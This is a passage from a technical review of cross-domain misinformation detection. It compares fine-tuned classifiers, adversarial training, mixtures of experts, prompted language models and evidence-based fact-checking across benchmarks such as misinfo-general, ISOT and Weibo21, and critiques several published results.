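Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on BERT's vectors of 768 numbers, v is 769. With 10,000 texts from each domain and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 4.9, but an error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting a particular detector's error.

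### Six kinds of change in one benchmark

Measuring the effect of each change requires a dataset large enough to vary one thing at a time. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2025) introduces such a dataset, misinfo-general, with 4.2 million English-language articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. The researchers removed duplicates and masked passages in which publishers named themselves. They labelled each article using its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. Articles from "questionable", conspiracy or pseudoscience, and satirical publishers count as unreliable, and all others as reliable.

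The detector was DeBERTa-v3 with most of its pretrained weights frozen. The researchers measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the detector's labels and the true ones. MCC is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, and it depends less on class balance than the F1 score does.

| What the test set contains | MCC in-domain | MCC on the test set |
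|---|---|---|
| Random articles (baseline) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Time: other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Event: articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic: the smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher: those with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Political bias: left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Political bias: right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Type: conspiracy and pseudoscience | 0.43 | 0.42 |
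| Type: "questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Each split puts roughly 20% of the articles in the test set, and the researchers repeated every split except the COVID-19 one for each year. For topics, an algorithm grouped the articles into events and the events into ten topics. For political bias, the detector trained on centrist publishers and those on the opposite side from the test publishers. For misinformation type, it trained on unreliable articles of the types not being tested, with different reliable articles in training and testing.

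Performance was modest even without a shift. In the baseline test, the F1 score was 0.86 for reliable articles and only 0.57 for unreliable ones, mainly because the detector missed many unreliable articles. Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose language model that the researchers prompted but did not train on the dataset, had an MCC of 0.25.

Performance fell most when right-leaning publishers were held out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the detector struggles to separate reliable from unreliable articles from these publishers. Unreliable right-leaning publishers are also far more common in the collection than other unreliable ones, so holding them out leaves fewer unreliable articles to learn from. Even with every group in the training set, the researchers estimated that the detector correctly classified 93% of articles from a typical reliable centrist publisher but 79%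 from a reliable right-leaning one. At those rates, a platform that acted on the detector's labels would wrongly flag the right-leaning publisher's articles three times as often.

Results differed greatly between questionable publishers and conspiracy sites. The researchers suggest that questionable publishers try to look like reliable ones, whereas conspiracy sites cover subjects of their own and are easier to recognise.

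COVID-19 brought many new words into the news but did not reduce the detector's performance, so domains can be easy to tell apart without the detector failing. However, the test is easier than it sounds, partly because the researchers selected articles with keywords such as "mask" and "lockdown", which also picked up articles on other subjects. More importantly, each article is labelled with its publisher's rating, so a detector could do well without recognising a single false claim about the virus.

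The same caution applies to every row of the table. Verhoeven and colleagues assume that a shift that hurts performance on publishers' ratings would also hurt performance on labels for individual articles. That seems reasonable for new publishers and political leanings, but less so for new events, because publishers' ratings mostly stay the same when the facts change.

### How quickly detectors age

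Detectors may go out of date quickly because news constantly introduces new people and events. Verhoeven and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this, and research on other language tasks offers some support. In *Temporal Generalization* (2025), a model trained on past news had 30% higher perplexity on later months than a model adapted with more recent data. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts wording, and a detector may not need to predict wording to classify text.

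Many studies test a detector on a single later period. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) argues that one such test can't show deterioration over time, because that requires measurements in several periods. In misinfo-general, six detectors, each trained on one year, classified articles from all six years. Those trained on 2020, 2021 and 2022 had MCCs of 0.45 to 0.47 on one another's years, about the same as on their own. The 2017 detector's MCC fell from 0.50 on its own year to 0.38 on 2022.

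Detectors trained on later years did worst on 2017, with MCCs between 0.26 and 0.34. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that the scores closely follow how many publishers the years have in common, so part of the loss may come from changes in the collection. The 30 cross-year scores average 0.40, higher than the 0.33 in the table, probably because the researchers combined the articles differently. The average loss over time is 0.06 using the 0.40 figure and 0.13 using the 0.33 figure.

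Other studies found that detectors age slowly. Splitting ISOT by date reduced average precision only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021) followed detectors for 26 weeks on GossipCop, a collection of entertainment news. Text-based detection got worse in the first few weeks, then stayed fairly stable from week 5 to week 25. *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (2019) tested a detector that used the way stories spread on Twitter. The detector deteriorated slightly, and only after 180 days.

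The F1 score of Kishi and colleagues' BERT detector dropped by 0.17 between the 2019 and 2020 editions of the news collection that misinfo-general also draws on. The MCC in misinfo-general dropped much less over the same two years, from 0.44 to 0.40. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the setups also differ. Verhoeven and colleagues tested only publishers that were in the training set and gave each publisher a single rating for all years. If a new edition also adds publishers, a test on it measures the effect of those publishers as well as the passage of time.

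A detector that screens the same group of publishers may therefore not need retraining every few months. There is less reason to expect it to stay accurate on false claims that first appear after training, because the most stable results come from datasets whose labels describe publishers.

### A transfer that works in only one direction

The direction of transfer can matter as much as the pair of datasets. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, July 2026) reports tests of a detector built on XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages. The tests used two collections of Urdu news, Ax-to-Grind (10,083 articles) and Notri-Fact (13,388). About half the articles in each are fake.

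| Training set | Test set | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | Ax-to-Grind | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Notri-Fact | Notri-Fact | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 0.771 | 0.773 |
| Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact | 0.005 | 0.501 |

In the failed transfer, the detector labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles (99.7%) as fake. The reported score of 0.005 matches the F1 score for the "real" class alone. It can't be the macro F1 score, the average over both classes, as Haroon calls it. When half the articles are fake, a detector that labels nearly everything fake still has an F1 score of about 0.67 for the fake class, so the average would be about 0.34. The failure is just as serious either way, since the accuracy is no better than guessing.

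Haroon attributes this to text length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real articles tend to be brief news dispatches. A detector trained on Ax-to-Grind can therefore lower its loss by labeling long texts as fake. In Notri-Fact, both classes average about 160 to 170 words, so a detector using that rule labels almost everything as fake. A detector trained on Notri-Fact can't rely on length, so it has to learn other cues, some of which also work on Ax-to-Grind.

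A length cue would fit the results, but Haroon did not test for one directly. In one experiment, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words before training and testing, and the F1 score fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. The detector therefore doesn't need long texts to do well in-domain. It could still be using length, because a real article of 35 words is shorter than a fake one cut to 50. Running the shortened version on Notri-Fact would be the decisive test.

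Length is also less useful within Ax-to-Grind than the averages suggest. Half of its articles have 39 tokens or fewer and 90% have at most 193, so a minority of very long articles raises the average for fakes. Length can't distinguish real from fake for most of the short articles. It could still explain the collapse, because the average Notri-Fact article is longer than about 90% of the training articles, and Ax-to-Grind articles of that length are probably mostly fake.

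Length is unlikely to be the only cause of such failures. Haroon also tested transfer between ISOT and WELFake, a larger English collection, and accuracy was about 0.50 in both directions. Real and fake articles in ISOT have similar average lengths (395 and 429 words), so a length rule would do little to separate them. The real articles all come from Reuters, so a detector trained on ISOT can more easily learn to recognize Reuters articles.

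Ben-David and colleagues' bound can't explain why the Urdu transfer failed in only one direction. The divergence and λ are the same in both directions, so the bound's upper limits on error differ only because of the detectors' in-domain errors, which were 0.071 for the failed transfer and 0.047 for the successful one. The failed transfer had an error of 0.499, so the divergence and λ must add up to at least 0.428. The limit for the successful transfer is therefore at least 0.475, while its actual error was 0.227. The bound doesn't account for which of several equally good rules a detector learns from its training set.

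Both datasets are in Urdu, so the experiment doesn't show how a detector performs in another language. Verhoeven and colleagues list studies in which performance fell on unseen languages or cultures, but their own benchmark includes only English articles. A model like XLM-RoBERTa can process a language it wasn't fine-tuned on. But a new language usually also means new publishers, topics and fact-checkers, so a lower score wouldn't show how much of the loss was due to the language itself.

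### Which changes cost most

In the misinfo-general results, the detector's performance fell more on a new kind of publisher than on new dates or events. Its MCC fell by about two thirds when right-leaning publishers were held out of training, and by nearly half when questionable ones were. It fell by roughly a fifth on new topics and on small, unfamiliar publishers. Performance can fall even further on an entirely different dataset, as in the Urdu and ISOT results, because the publishers, topics, text lengths and labelling rules may all change at once.

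The studies disagree most about how much unfamiliar publishers reduce a detector's performance. In misinfo-general, the MCC fell by only 0.10 on unfamiliar publishers, while detectors trained on ISOT are often no better than guessing on other data. Differences in the training data explain much of this gap. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on only the most prolific publisher in each rating category, the drop grew from 0.10 to about 0.5, even though each training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles. The drop was smaller when they included the top two or three. Results from a detector trained on one newswire and a handful of websites, as in ISOT, are therefore weak evidence of how well a more broadly trained detector would transfer.

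Some transfers between datasets also work fairly well. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) classifies short claims using a direction in a language model's internal activations that separates false statements from true ones. Directions computed on LIAR and FACTORS, two datasets of claims, each lost 5–10% of their accuracy when tested on the other dataset. Directions from a third dataset, AVERITEC, transferred less reliably, which the paper attributes to how heavily AVERITEC's claims depend on accompanying evidence. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy, whereas in Verma's audit the larger model lost more. These findings are compatible because Verma fine-tuned all of a model's weights on a corpus with a strong shortcut, while *Latent Fact-Checking* uses what the model had already learned.

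The effect of a change in labelling rules on accuracy is the least certain. None of these experiments changes the rules but keeps the texts the same, so when a detector fails on a new dataset, some of its "errors" may be disagreements between the people who labelled the old dataset and those who labelled the new one.

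## Pooled training, mixtures of experts and language models as ways to serve many domains

The most obvious way to prepare a detector for many domains is to train it on labelled texts from many domains at once. This pooled training needs no new techniques, and it makes the detector rely less on any shortcut that works in only one dataset. But the largest datasets supply most of the training texts and therefore most of the loss, so the detector fits them best. Improving detection in one domain can also worsen it in another. Sheikhqoraei, Heshmati and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern as a seesaw in *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks*.

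An average can hide such differences. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on Weibo21, a collection of 9,074 Chinese social media posts from nine domains. One detector averaged 88.7% accuracy, but its accuracy was 97.4% on military news and 75.0% on science. Science is the smallest domain, with 236 posts, but the military domain has only 339, so size alone does not explain the gap.

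Researchers have tried to improve on plain pooling in three main ways: removing domain information from the detector's vectors, dividing the work among several small networks, and prompting a large language model without fine-tuning it for the task.

### Removing domain information

If the encoder's vector contains no information about a text's domain, the classifier cannot use a shortcut that depends on the domain. Adversarial training is meant to produce such vectors. The developer adds a second classifier, the domain discriminator, which is trained to predict the text's domain from the same vector.

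Training now involves two losses. L_label measures the errors on "real" and "fake", and L_domain measures the discriminator's errors on domains. Each update adjusts the discriminator to lower L_domain. It adjusts the encoder and the real-or-fake classifier to lower

L = L_label − β L_domain

The minus sign makes the encoder's loss fall when the discriminator does worse. The constant β sets how much accuracy on the labels the developer will give up to hide the domain.

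The word "mask" helps to identify COVID-19 news. Suppose that if the encoder stopped representing it, L_label would rise from 0.20 to 0.25 and L_domain from 0.50 to 1.50. With β = 0.1, the total loss, L_label − β × L_domain, would fall from 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 to 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, so training would push the encoder to drop the word.

EANN (Event Adversarial Neural Network), from 2018, was an early misinformation detector of this kind. It treats each news event as a domain and uses both text and images. Sheikhqoraei and colleagues describe its event discriminator as removing features specific to one event and leaving those that events share. Training EANN requires event labels but no information about the event it will later be used on. Other versions also train on unlabelled texts from the new domain, so that the encoder can make those texts hard to distinguish from the old ones.

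Adversarial training reduces the divergence between domains in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but it does not fix conflicting labels. It can also do harm when the share of fakes differs between domains. Suppose 90% of texts are fake in one domain and 10% in another. If the vectors have the same distribution in both, the classifier flags the same share *f* of texts in each. Its error rates are then at least |0.9 − *f*| and |0.1 − *f*|, which add up to at least 0.8. The average error across the two domains is therefore at least 40%, however good the encoder is, because the training removed information about the domain that helped predict the label.

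EANN has not done well on unfamiliar domains. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, a study of user modelling, reports a test in which detectors were trained on two of three domains (politics, entertainment and COVID-19) and tested on the third. EANN's F1 score was between 0.52 and 0.58, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 when the training data also included the third domain. The researchers ran EANN for comparison with their own method, so they had little reason to tune it carefully.

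A few labelled texts from the new domain can help a lot more. In *Invariant Subgraphs for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection via Causal Disentanglement*, Gong, Sinnott and colleagues tested CADA, an adversarial add-on for existing detectors, with 80 labelled posts about COVID-19. On Twitter posts, it raised the accuracy of a detector based on RoBERTa from 47.9% to 71.1%. On posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, the same detector's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 83.9%, but another's fell from 68.8% to 68.4%. The comparison does not separate the effect of the adversarial loss from that of the labelled posts, which alone might account for much of the gain.

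### Experts and a gate

A mixture of experts keeps the differences between domains and assigns them to different parts of the model. Each expert is a small neural network that processes the text's vector. Another small network, the gate, calculates how much weight each expert's output should have. In the version that Feng and colleagues use,

α = softmax(W · ReLU([z ; e]))

output = α₁E₁(z) + α₂E₂(z) + … + αₙEₙ(z)

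Here z is the text's vector, e is a vector that represents the domain, W is a table of weights, and Eᵢ(z) is the output of expert i. The semicolon joins the two vectors end to end, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As in a detector's final layer, softmax makes the weights α add up to 1.

If three experts gave a text "fake" scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the gate's weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined score would be 0.63 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.73. In practice the experts usually return vectors, and a final layer classifies their weighted sum.

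Training creates a vector e only for each known domain, so a detector that relies on these vectors has trouble with an event that nobody anticipated. M3FEND, a mixture of experts that uses domain vectors, was tested in the three-domain comparison above. Its F1 score was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the training data included the target domain, but only about 0.64 in each domain when they did not.

MERMAID, a mixture of experts from 2025, avoids the problem because its gate uses only the content of the text, so it can process a text from any domain. But whether the gate chooses suitable experts for texts from a new domain depends on how much they resemble the training texts.

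### Prompting a language model

The third approach uses a large language model without training it on labelled texts. In zero-shot detection, the developer gives the model an instruction and the text to be classified, and asks for a one-word answer. In few-shot detection, the prompt also contains a few labelled examples, but the model's weights still don't change.

Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, wrote three prompts for each setting. In the longest zero-shot prompt, they told the model to consider the text's claims, sources and tone. They defined real news as accurate, verifiable and objective, and fake news as verifiably false, intentionally misleading or lacking credible sources.

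A model used in this way cannot pick up a dataset's shortcuts from thousands of examples. It also cannot learn the dataset's labelling rules unless the prompt explains them or includes examples that make them clear. It does have general knowledge from pretraining, which may include the facts behind a claim. Some systems also give the model documents retrieved from the web, which makes the task a form of evidence-based verification.

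The approaches ask for different things in advance:

| Approach | Needed for training | Needed from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fine-tuning | Labelled texts from several domains | Nothing |
| Adversarial training | The same, plus domain labels | Nothing, or unlabelled texts, depending on the version |
| Experts with domain vectors | The same, plus domain labels | The domain's identity, and training texts from it |
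| Experts with a content-based gate | A large, varied set of labelled texts | Nothing |
| Zero-shot prompting | No labelled texts | Nothing |
| Few-shot prompting | No training | A few labelled examples, ideally from the new domain |

### Twelve methods on ten datasets

Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested most of these approaches under one protocol. Their twelve methods were three classifiers based on word frequencies, three older types of neural network, fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, MERMAID, and three prompted language models (Llama3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Zephyr-7B-beta). They did not include an adversarial detector.

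The ten English datasets range from 326 to 44,271 texts. They include ISOT, a version of LIAR, celebrity gossip, COVID-19 posts, news about the war in Syria, and articles and posts about the Notre-Dame fire. Dell'Oglio and colleagues treated each dataset as a domain and reduced all labels to "real" and "fake". Because the datasets differ in size and type of text as well as topic, a loss of accuracy between two of them can have several causes at once.

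They ran four experiments:

1. In the in-domain experiment, they trained and tested each method on separate parts of the same dataset.
2. In the cross-dataset experiment, they trained on one whole dataset and tested on the other nine.
3. In the pooled experiment, they trained on 2,000 texts, 100 real and 100 fake ones from each dataset, and tested on the remaining texts.
4. In the leave-one-out experiment, they trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth.

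MERMAID was tested only in the last two, because its gate has to be trained on several domains. The table shows average scores over the ten datasets, except in the cross-dataset column, which shows medians.

| Method | In-domain | Cross-dataset (median) | Pooled | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| MERMAID | – | – | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
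| Llama3-8B, zero-shot | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta, zero-shot | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

DeBERTa was the best method when it had training texts from the test dataset, but it lost most of its advantage without them. The language models' scores barely changed, as expected, because the zero-shot models were the same in all four experiments and only the selection of test texts varied.

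Dell'Oglio and colleagues call these figures F1 scores, but they appear to be accuracy. In the in-domain experiment, one of the older networks labelled every article in a dataset of fake news and satire as fake. Its reported score is 0.58, which is the share of fake articles in that dataset and therefore the network's accuracy. Its F1 score averaged over the two classes would be 0.37.

If the leave-one-out scores follow the same rule, they look much weaker, because a program that always chose the more common label in each dataset would average 0.57, only slightly below DeBERTa's 0.60 and MERMAID's 0.63. On LIAR, DeBERTa's 0.45 is about what a program would score by calling every statement fake.

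#### A few labelled texts from the right domain

The pooled and leave-one-out experiments show how much a small number of relevant texts can improve a detector's performance. In the leave-one-out experiment, DeBERTa trained on between 27,000 and 71,000 texts, none from the test dataset. In the pooled experiment, it trained on only 2,000 texts, 200 from each dataset. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.89 on the Notre-Dame fire dataset and from 0.44 to 0.94 on Cidii, a dataset about Islamic issues.

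Some of this gain may come from learning each dataset's shortcuts. With 200 ISOT articles in the pool, DeBERTa scored 0.98 on ISOT, where house style alone almost determines the label. The pooled experiment can't show whether the detector learned something about false news from the 200 texts or only how each collection differs from the others.

The leave-one-out pool is also less varied than one would expect from nine datasets, because ISOT makes up 62% of all the texts and the three largest datasets together make up 95%. Dell'Oglio and colleagues kept these proportions on purpose, since a real developer would use all the available data. But when a small dataset is held out, most of DeBERTa's training texts come from ISOT, which draws on one newswire and a group of unreliable websites. DeBERTa's best leave-one-out score, 0.83, was on ISOT, the only case in which ISOT was missing from the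 pool, but that may simply be because ISOT is easy.

#### Problems in the published tables

In the leave-one-out results, logistic regression and BERT have identical scores on all ten datasets, as do a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network. Different methods would almost never match so exactly, so at least one row in each pair is probably a copying error. The rows for DeBERTa, MERMAID and the language models do not have this problem.

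Two further tables compare how well detectors transfer between different kinds of dataset. According to the captions, each column is a training dataset, but the text sometimes describes the columns as test datasets. The language models' scores fit the text's description better. Llama3-8B scores 0.88 or 0.89 in the Cidii column and 0.52 or 0.53 in the column for news about Syria, nearly the same as when it is tested on those datasets.

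Dell'Oglio and colleagues conclude from these tables that detectors trained on articles transfer better to short texts than detectors trained on short texts do to articles, and that detectors trained on a single event do poorly on general news. Both conclusions are plausible, but they depend on which reading is correct.

### Why MERMAID's gate collapsed

MERMAID did worse than DeBERTa in the pooled experiment, although its designers built it for several domains. On Cidii it scored 0.25, far below what guessing would score. Dell'Oglio and colleagues attribute this to routing collapse, in which the gate sends nearly every text to the same expert.

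Collapse can result from a feedback loop. An expert's updates are proportional to the weight the gate gives it. If one expert happens to do slightly better early in training, the gate gives it more weight, so it receives larger updates and improves faster than the others. Only 200 texts per dataset provide little evidence to correct an early preference.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues used two statistics to diagnose the problem. The first is the entropy of the gate's weights, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, which is zero when one expert gets all the weight for a text and highest when all experts get equal weight. The second is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the experts' total weights over a batch of texts divided by their mean. It is 0 when the totals are equal. If there is one expert for each of the ten datasets, it reaches √9 = 3 when a single expert gets all the weight in the batch.

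The entropy was below 0.2 on nine of the ten datasets, and the coefficient of variation was between 1.6 and 3.0. These figures alone don't prove that the gate failed, because a gate that correctly sent every celebrity story to a celebrity expert would have the same values on the celebrity dataset.

A combined test set with equal numbers of texts from all ten datasets is more informative. The coefficient there was 2.42, the value ten experts would produce if one received about 83% of the weight and the other nine shared the rest equally. If each dataset had its own expert, the weight would be spread more widely, at least in batches that mixed the datasets.

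More training data improved MERMAID's scores on some datasets but not all. In a smaller test with six datasets, Dell'Oglio and colleagues raised the number of training texts per dataset from 200 to 400. MERMAID's score rose from 0.52 to 0.82 on Cidii and from 0.47 to 0.68 on celebrity gossip, but fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on ISOT and from 0.64 to 0.54 on the combined test. When they trained on 40% of every dataset, about 28,600 texts in total, MERMAID reached 0.91 on Cidii but still scored below DeBERTa on eight of the ten datasets.

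MERMAID came out ahead only in the leave-one-out experiment, where it scored higher than DeBERTa on eight of the ten datasets. Two of the datasets count satire as real, so Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated the experiment without them, which removed 812 texts, about 1% of the total. MERMAID's average over the remaining eight datasets fell from 0.61 to 0.58, while DeBERTa's stayed at 0.58. A content-based gate may still be useful with a large and varied training set, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

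### What explains the language models' lead

Qwen3-32B beat MERMAID by ten points on average in the leave-one-out experiment. It was far ahead on Cidii (0.92 against 0.47) and on COVID-19 posts (0.83 against 0.48). But MERMAID did better by 11 points on each of the two datasets that label satire as real.

The labelling rule probably explains that exception. Qwen3's prompt defines fake news as containing verifiably false information, and satire usually contains some. When one of the satire datasets was held out, MERMAID could still learn the unusual rule from the other. A developer who knows the rule could fix this by adding a sentence about satire to Qwen3's prompt.

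#### Knowledge from pretraining

The language models may have been pretrained on the test material. All three are newer than the texts in the ten datasets, which date from 2007 to 2021, so their pretraining data could have included the articles, the fact-checks of those articles, or the labeled datasets themselves.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues think the effect is probably small, because examples from other domains sometimes lowered the models' scores. This is a weak argument, since poorly chosen examples could mislead a model whether or not it had seen the test text. The ISOT results are better evidence, because Qwen3-32B scored only 0.75 on this public, widely used dataset and so had evidently not memorised all the labels.

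Even a model that has not memorised the labels can benefit from its pretraining data, because reliable accounts of the Notre-Dame fire and the early pandemic were easy to find by the time it was pretrained. Using such accounts to detect old falsehoods is legitimate, but the data cannot include accounts of claims invented later. The 0.73 is therefore a better estimate of performance on recirculated falsehoods than on new ones. Dell'Oglio and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter test, with only texts published after the model's pretraining.

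The zero-shot models also benefited from the test datasets, because the researchers chose each model's prompt by comparing scores on labelled validation texts from all ten. The benefit was probably small, since there were only three prompts to choose from.

#### Examples can help or mislead

Six labelled examples from the same dataset as the test texts improved some results. Llama3-8B's in-domain score on ISOT rose from 0.73 without examples to 0.88 with them. In the leave-one-out experiment, where the examples came from other datasets, its score on ISOT fell from 0.74 to 0.63.

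The score also depends on which examples happen to be chosen. Dell'Oglio and colleagues drew three random sets of examples for each held-out dataset, and Qwen3-32B's score on Cidii averaged 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.14. They then used the six training texts most similar to each test text as examples. This raised Zephyr's score on the combined test from 0.55 to 0.71 but lowered Llama3-8B's score on PolitiFact from 0.72 to 0.60. The method also needs a pool of labelled texts that resemble the new ones, which is not available for a sudden event.

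#### Other tests of prompting

Other studies have found lower scores. The two prompted models in *Truth over Tricks* were right less than 60% of the time. In the study of user modelling, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, had F1 scores of 0.64 on politics, 0.43 on entertainment and 0.62 on COVID-19. The studies used different prompts, datasets and models, so the 0.73 does not show what prompting can achieve in general.

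Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo, in *Too Good to Be True?*, tested larger models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 184 news items. They instructed the models to ignore prior factual knowledge and judge only features such as coherence, sourcing and sensational language. In the first of two experiments, the four models identified between 94.6% and 100% of the fake items, but only one, Llama 3.1 70B, identified more than 90% of the true ones. Prior knowledge may still have influenced the answers, but the false alarms suggest that wording is an unreliable guide even for a capable model.

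None of these results comes from the strongest models available in late 2026. Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested three small open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model generates intermediate steps before its answer. Larger models store more facts and can reason about them, so the scores probably understate what prompting can do today. Even a much better model would lack information about events after its pretraining unless it could search for evidence.

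Prompting is also slow. On the same graphics processor, Qwen3-32B took about 1.5 seconds per text, while DeBERTa took between 2 and 10 milliseconds. At 4 milliseconds per text, DeBERTa would process a million posts in a little over an hour, while Qwen3-32B would need 17 days. A platform could spread the work over many processors, or use a fast detector to choose which posts the language model should check.

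### Newer remedies

Several methods from 2026 add information that a plain text classifier lacks, or change how the detector learns from rare domains. Their developers ran the comparisons and chose the competing methods and settings, so the gains may be smaller in independent tests.

#### Distillation for rare domains

Feng and colleagues address domains that are known but have few examples. They train a mixture of experts, the "teacher", and smaller "students", one for each domain. The students learn to predict the labels and to reproduce the teacher's vectors and probabilities. They also learn to match one another, which discourages each from relying on patterns specific to its own domain. This transfer from one model to another is called distillation.

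Average accuracy on Weibo21 was almost the same as the best rival's, at 91.63% compared with 91.58%. The gain was in the weakest domain, where accuracy was 2.7 points higher than the best result from any rival. On two other collections, the weakest-domain gains were 1.2 and 6.5 points.

The tests on rare domains appear to be very small. On science news, the new method's 96.43% and another detector's 75.00% match 27 and 21 correct answers out of 28, so one post can change the result by more than three percentage points.

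The method uses images as well as text and needs domain labels for training. If a new post has no domain label, the method chooses the student model whose domain the post most resembles. A post about an entirely new subject would therefore go to a student trained on a different subject.

#### User modelling for unseen domains

The study of user modelling starts from the idea that people keep some of their habits when the topic changes. A language model writes a profile of each user from the news they have shared and commented on. It then predicts whether that user would repost other articles, compares the predictions with what the user did, and revises the profile until they match. The detector combines the profiles and comments with the text of the news.

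When the detector was trained on two domains and tested on the third, its F1 scores were 0.78 on politics, 0.73 on entertainment and 0.73 on COVID-19, which is 1.5 to 2.4 points above the best competing method in each domain. With training data from the test domain, the same detector scored between 0.89 and 0.96. The new method therefore closes only a small part of the gap, which is still 16 to 19 points. It also depends on users who were active in both the old and the new domains.

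#### Patterns in how news spreads

Gong and colleagues' own detector uses the network of replies and reposts around a post. It learns to divide this network into a part whose link with the label is stable across domains and a part that reflects the topic or platform, and it classifies the post from the stable part. When trained on general Twitter posts and tested on tweets about COVID-19, it was 71.3% accurate, compared with 70.3% for the best competing detector. Results varied by three to four points between runs, so this test does not show that either detector is more accurate.

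Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning through Evolution*, instead give a language model, Qwen3-8B, information about how news spreads, without changing the model's weights. Their system, MAGER, searches for useful patterns, such as suspicious users amplifying a story in sensational language. It starts with a set of candidate patterns, changes and combines them, and keeps those that help the model classify 100 labelled examples correctly and give sound reasons. For each new text, MAGER gives the model the parts of the network that match the best patterns.

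MAGER was more accurate than few-shot prompting on the text alone, by 6.8 points on PolitiFact and by 8.8 points on both GossipCop and MCFEND, a Chinese collection. Hand-picked patterns gave smaller gains, so about four points of the improvement came from the search. Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-4 raised accuracy on MCFEND only from 83.9% to 85.1%.

The patterns also transferred well. Those that MAGER found on GossipCop gave an accuracy of 81.9% on PolitiFact and 82.7% on MCFEND, about one point below the patterns found on those datasets. Fine-tuned detectors usually lose much more. However, the 81.2% accuracy on GossipCop is only about four points higher than labeling every article as real would give, since about 77% of the articles there are real.

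Both of these detectors need replies or reposts, which do not exist when a text first appears. If nobody has shared a text yet, MAGER has to classify it from its content alone.

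## Checking claims against evidence, and why results still depend on the domain

Evidence-based verification checks a claim against retrieved documents instead of judging its wording. A retriever searches a collection and returns the few documents that seem most relevant, and a verifier then judges the claim against them. The verdict can be "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and some datasets also allow "conflicting evidence". According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims about Wikipedia content, established this two-step design as the standard.

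There is good reason to expect evidence-based checking to transfer better across domains. The facts are in the documents, so a new topic needs new documents but not necessarily a new model, provided the retriever finds the right ones. The verifier has to learn a relation between two texts, such as whether one contradicts the other, and that relation should not depend on the publisher or the subject.

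### One claim, four places to fail

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ClimateCheck, a dataset that pairs social media claims about climate with abstracts of scientific papers. The claim was "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", and the correct verdict was "supported". The retriever returned an unrelated abstract about sea-surface temperature, and the system's verdict was "not enough information".

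First, the collection must contain the evidence. ClimateCheck has 394,269 abstracts, so it probably includes something relevant to ice caps, but other collections have gaps. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined 99 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For 33 of them, the dataset's archived web collection contained none of the pages the annotators had cited.

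The retriever then has to find the evidence. Many systems use BM25, which scores each document by the words it shares with the claim:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

The sum runs over the words t in the claim. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. With the usual constants, k = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs twice in an abstract of average length adds 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 times its weight, and a word that doesn't occur adds nothing. An abstract about "accelerating mass loss from polar glaciers" would score zero for the ice-cap claim because they share no words. Dense retrievers, which compare vectors instead of words, can match synonyms, but how well they do this depends on their training.

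Even with the right abstract, the verifier has to recognise that "disappearing fast" and "accelerating mass loss" describe the same thing. Usmanova and colleagues found that systems developed for encyclopaedic text often returned "not enough information" when a post paraphrased a scientific finding informally.

A system's verdict also has to match the dataset's labelling rule. ClimateFEVER is a dataset of climate claims checked against Wikipedia. Its annotation instructions don't specify whether evidence that is merely consistent with a claim "supports" it, so a system that learned a stricter rule on another dataset can be marked wrong.

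### Verdicts without evidence

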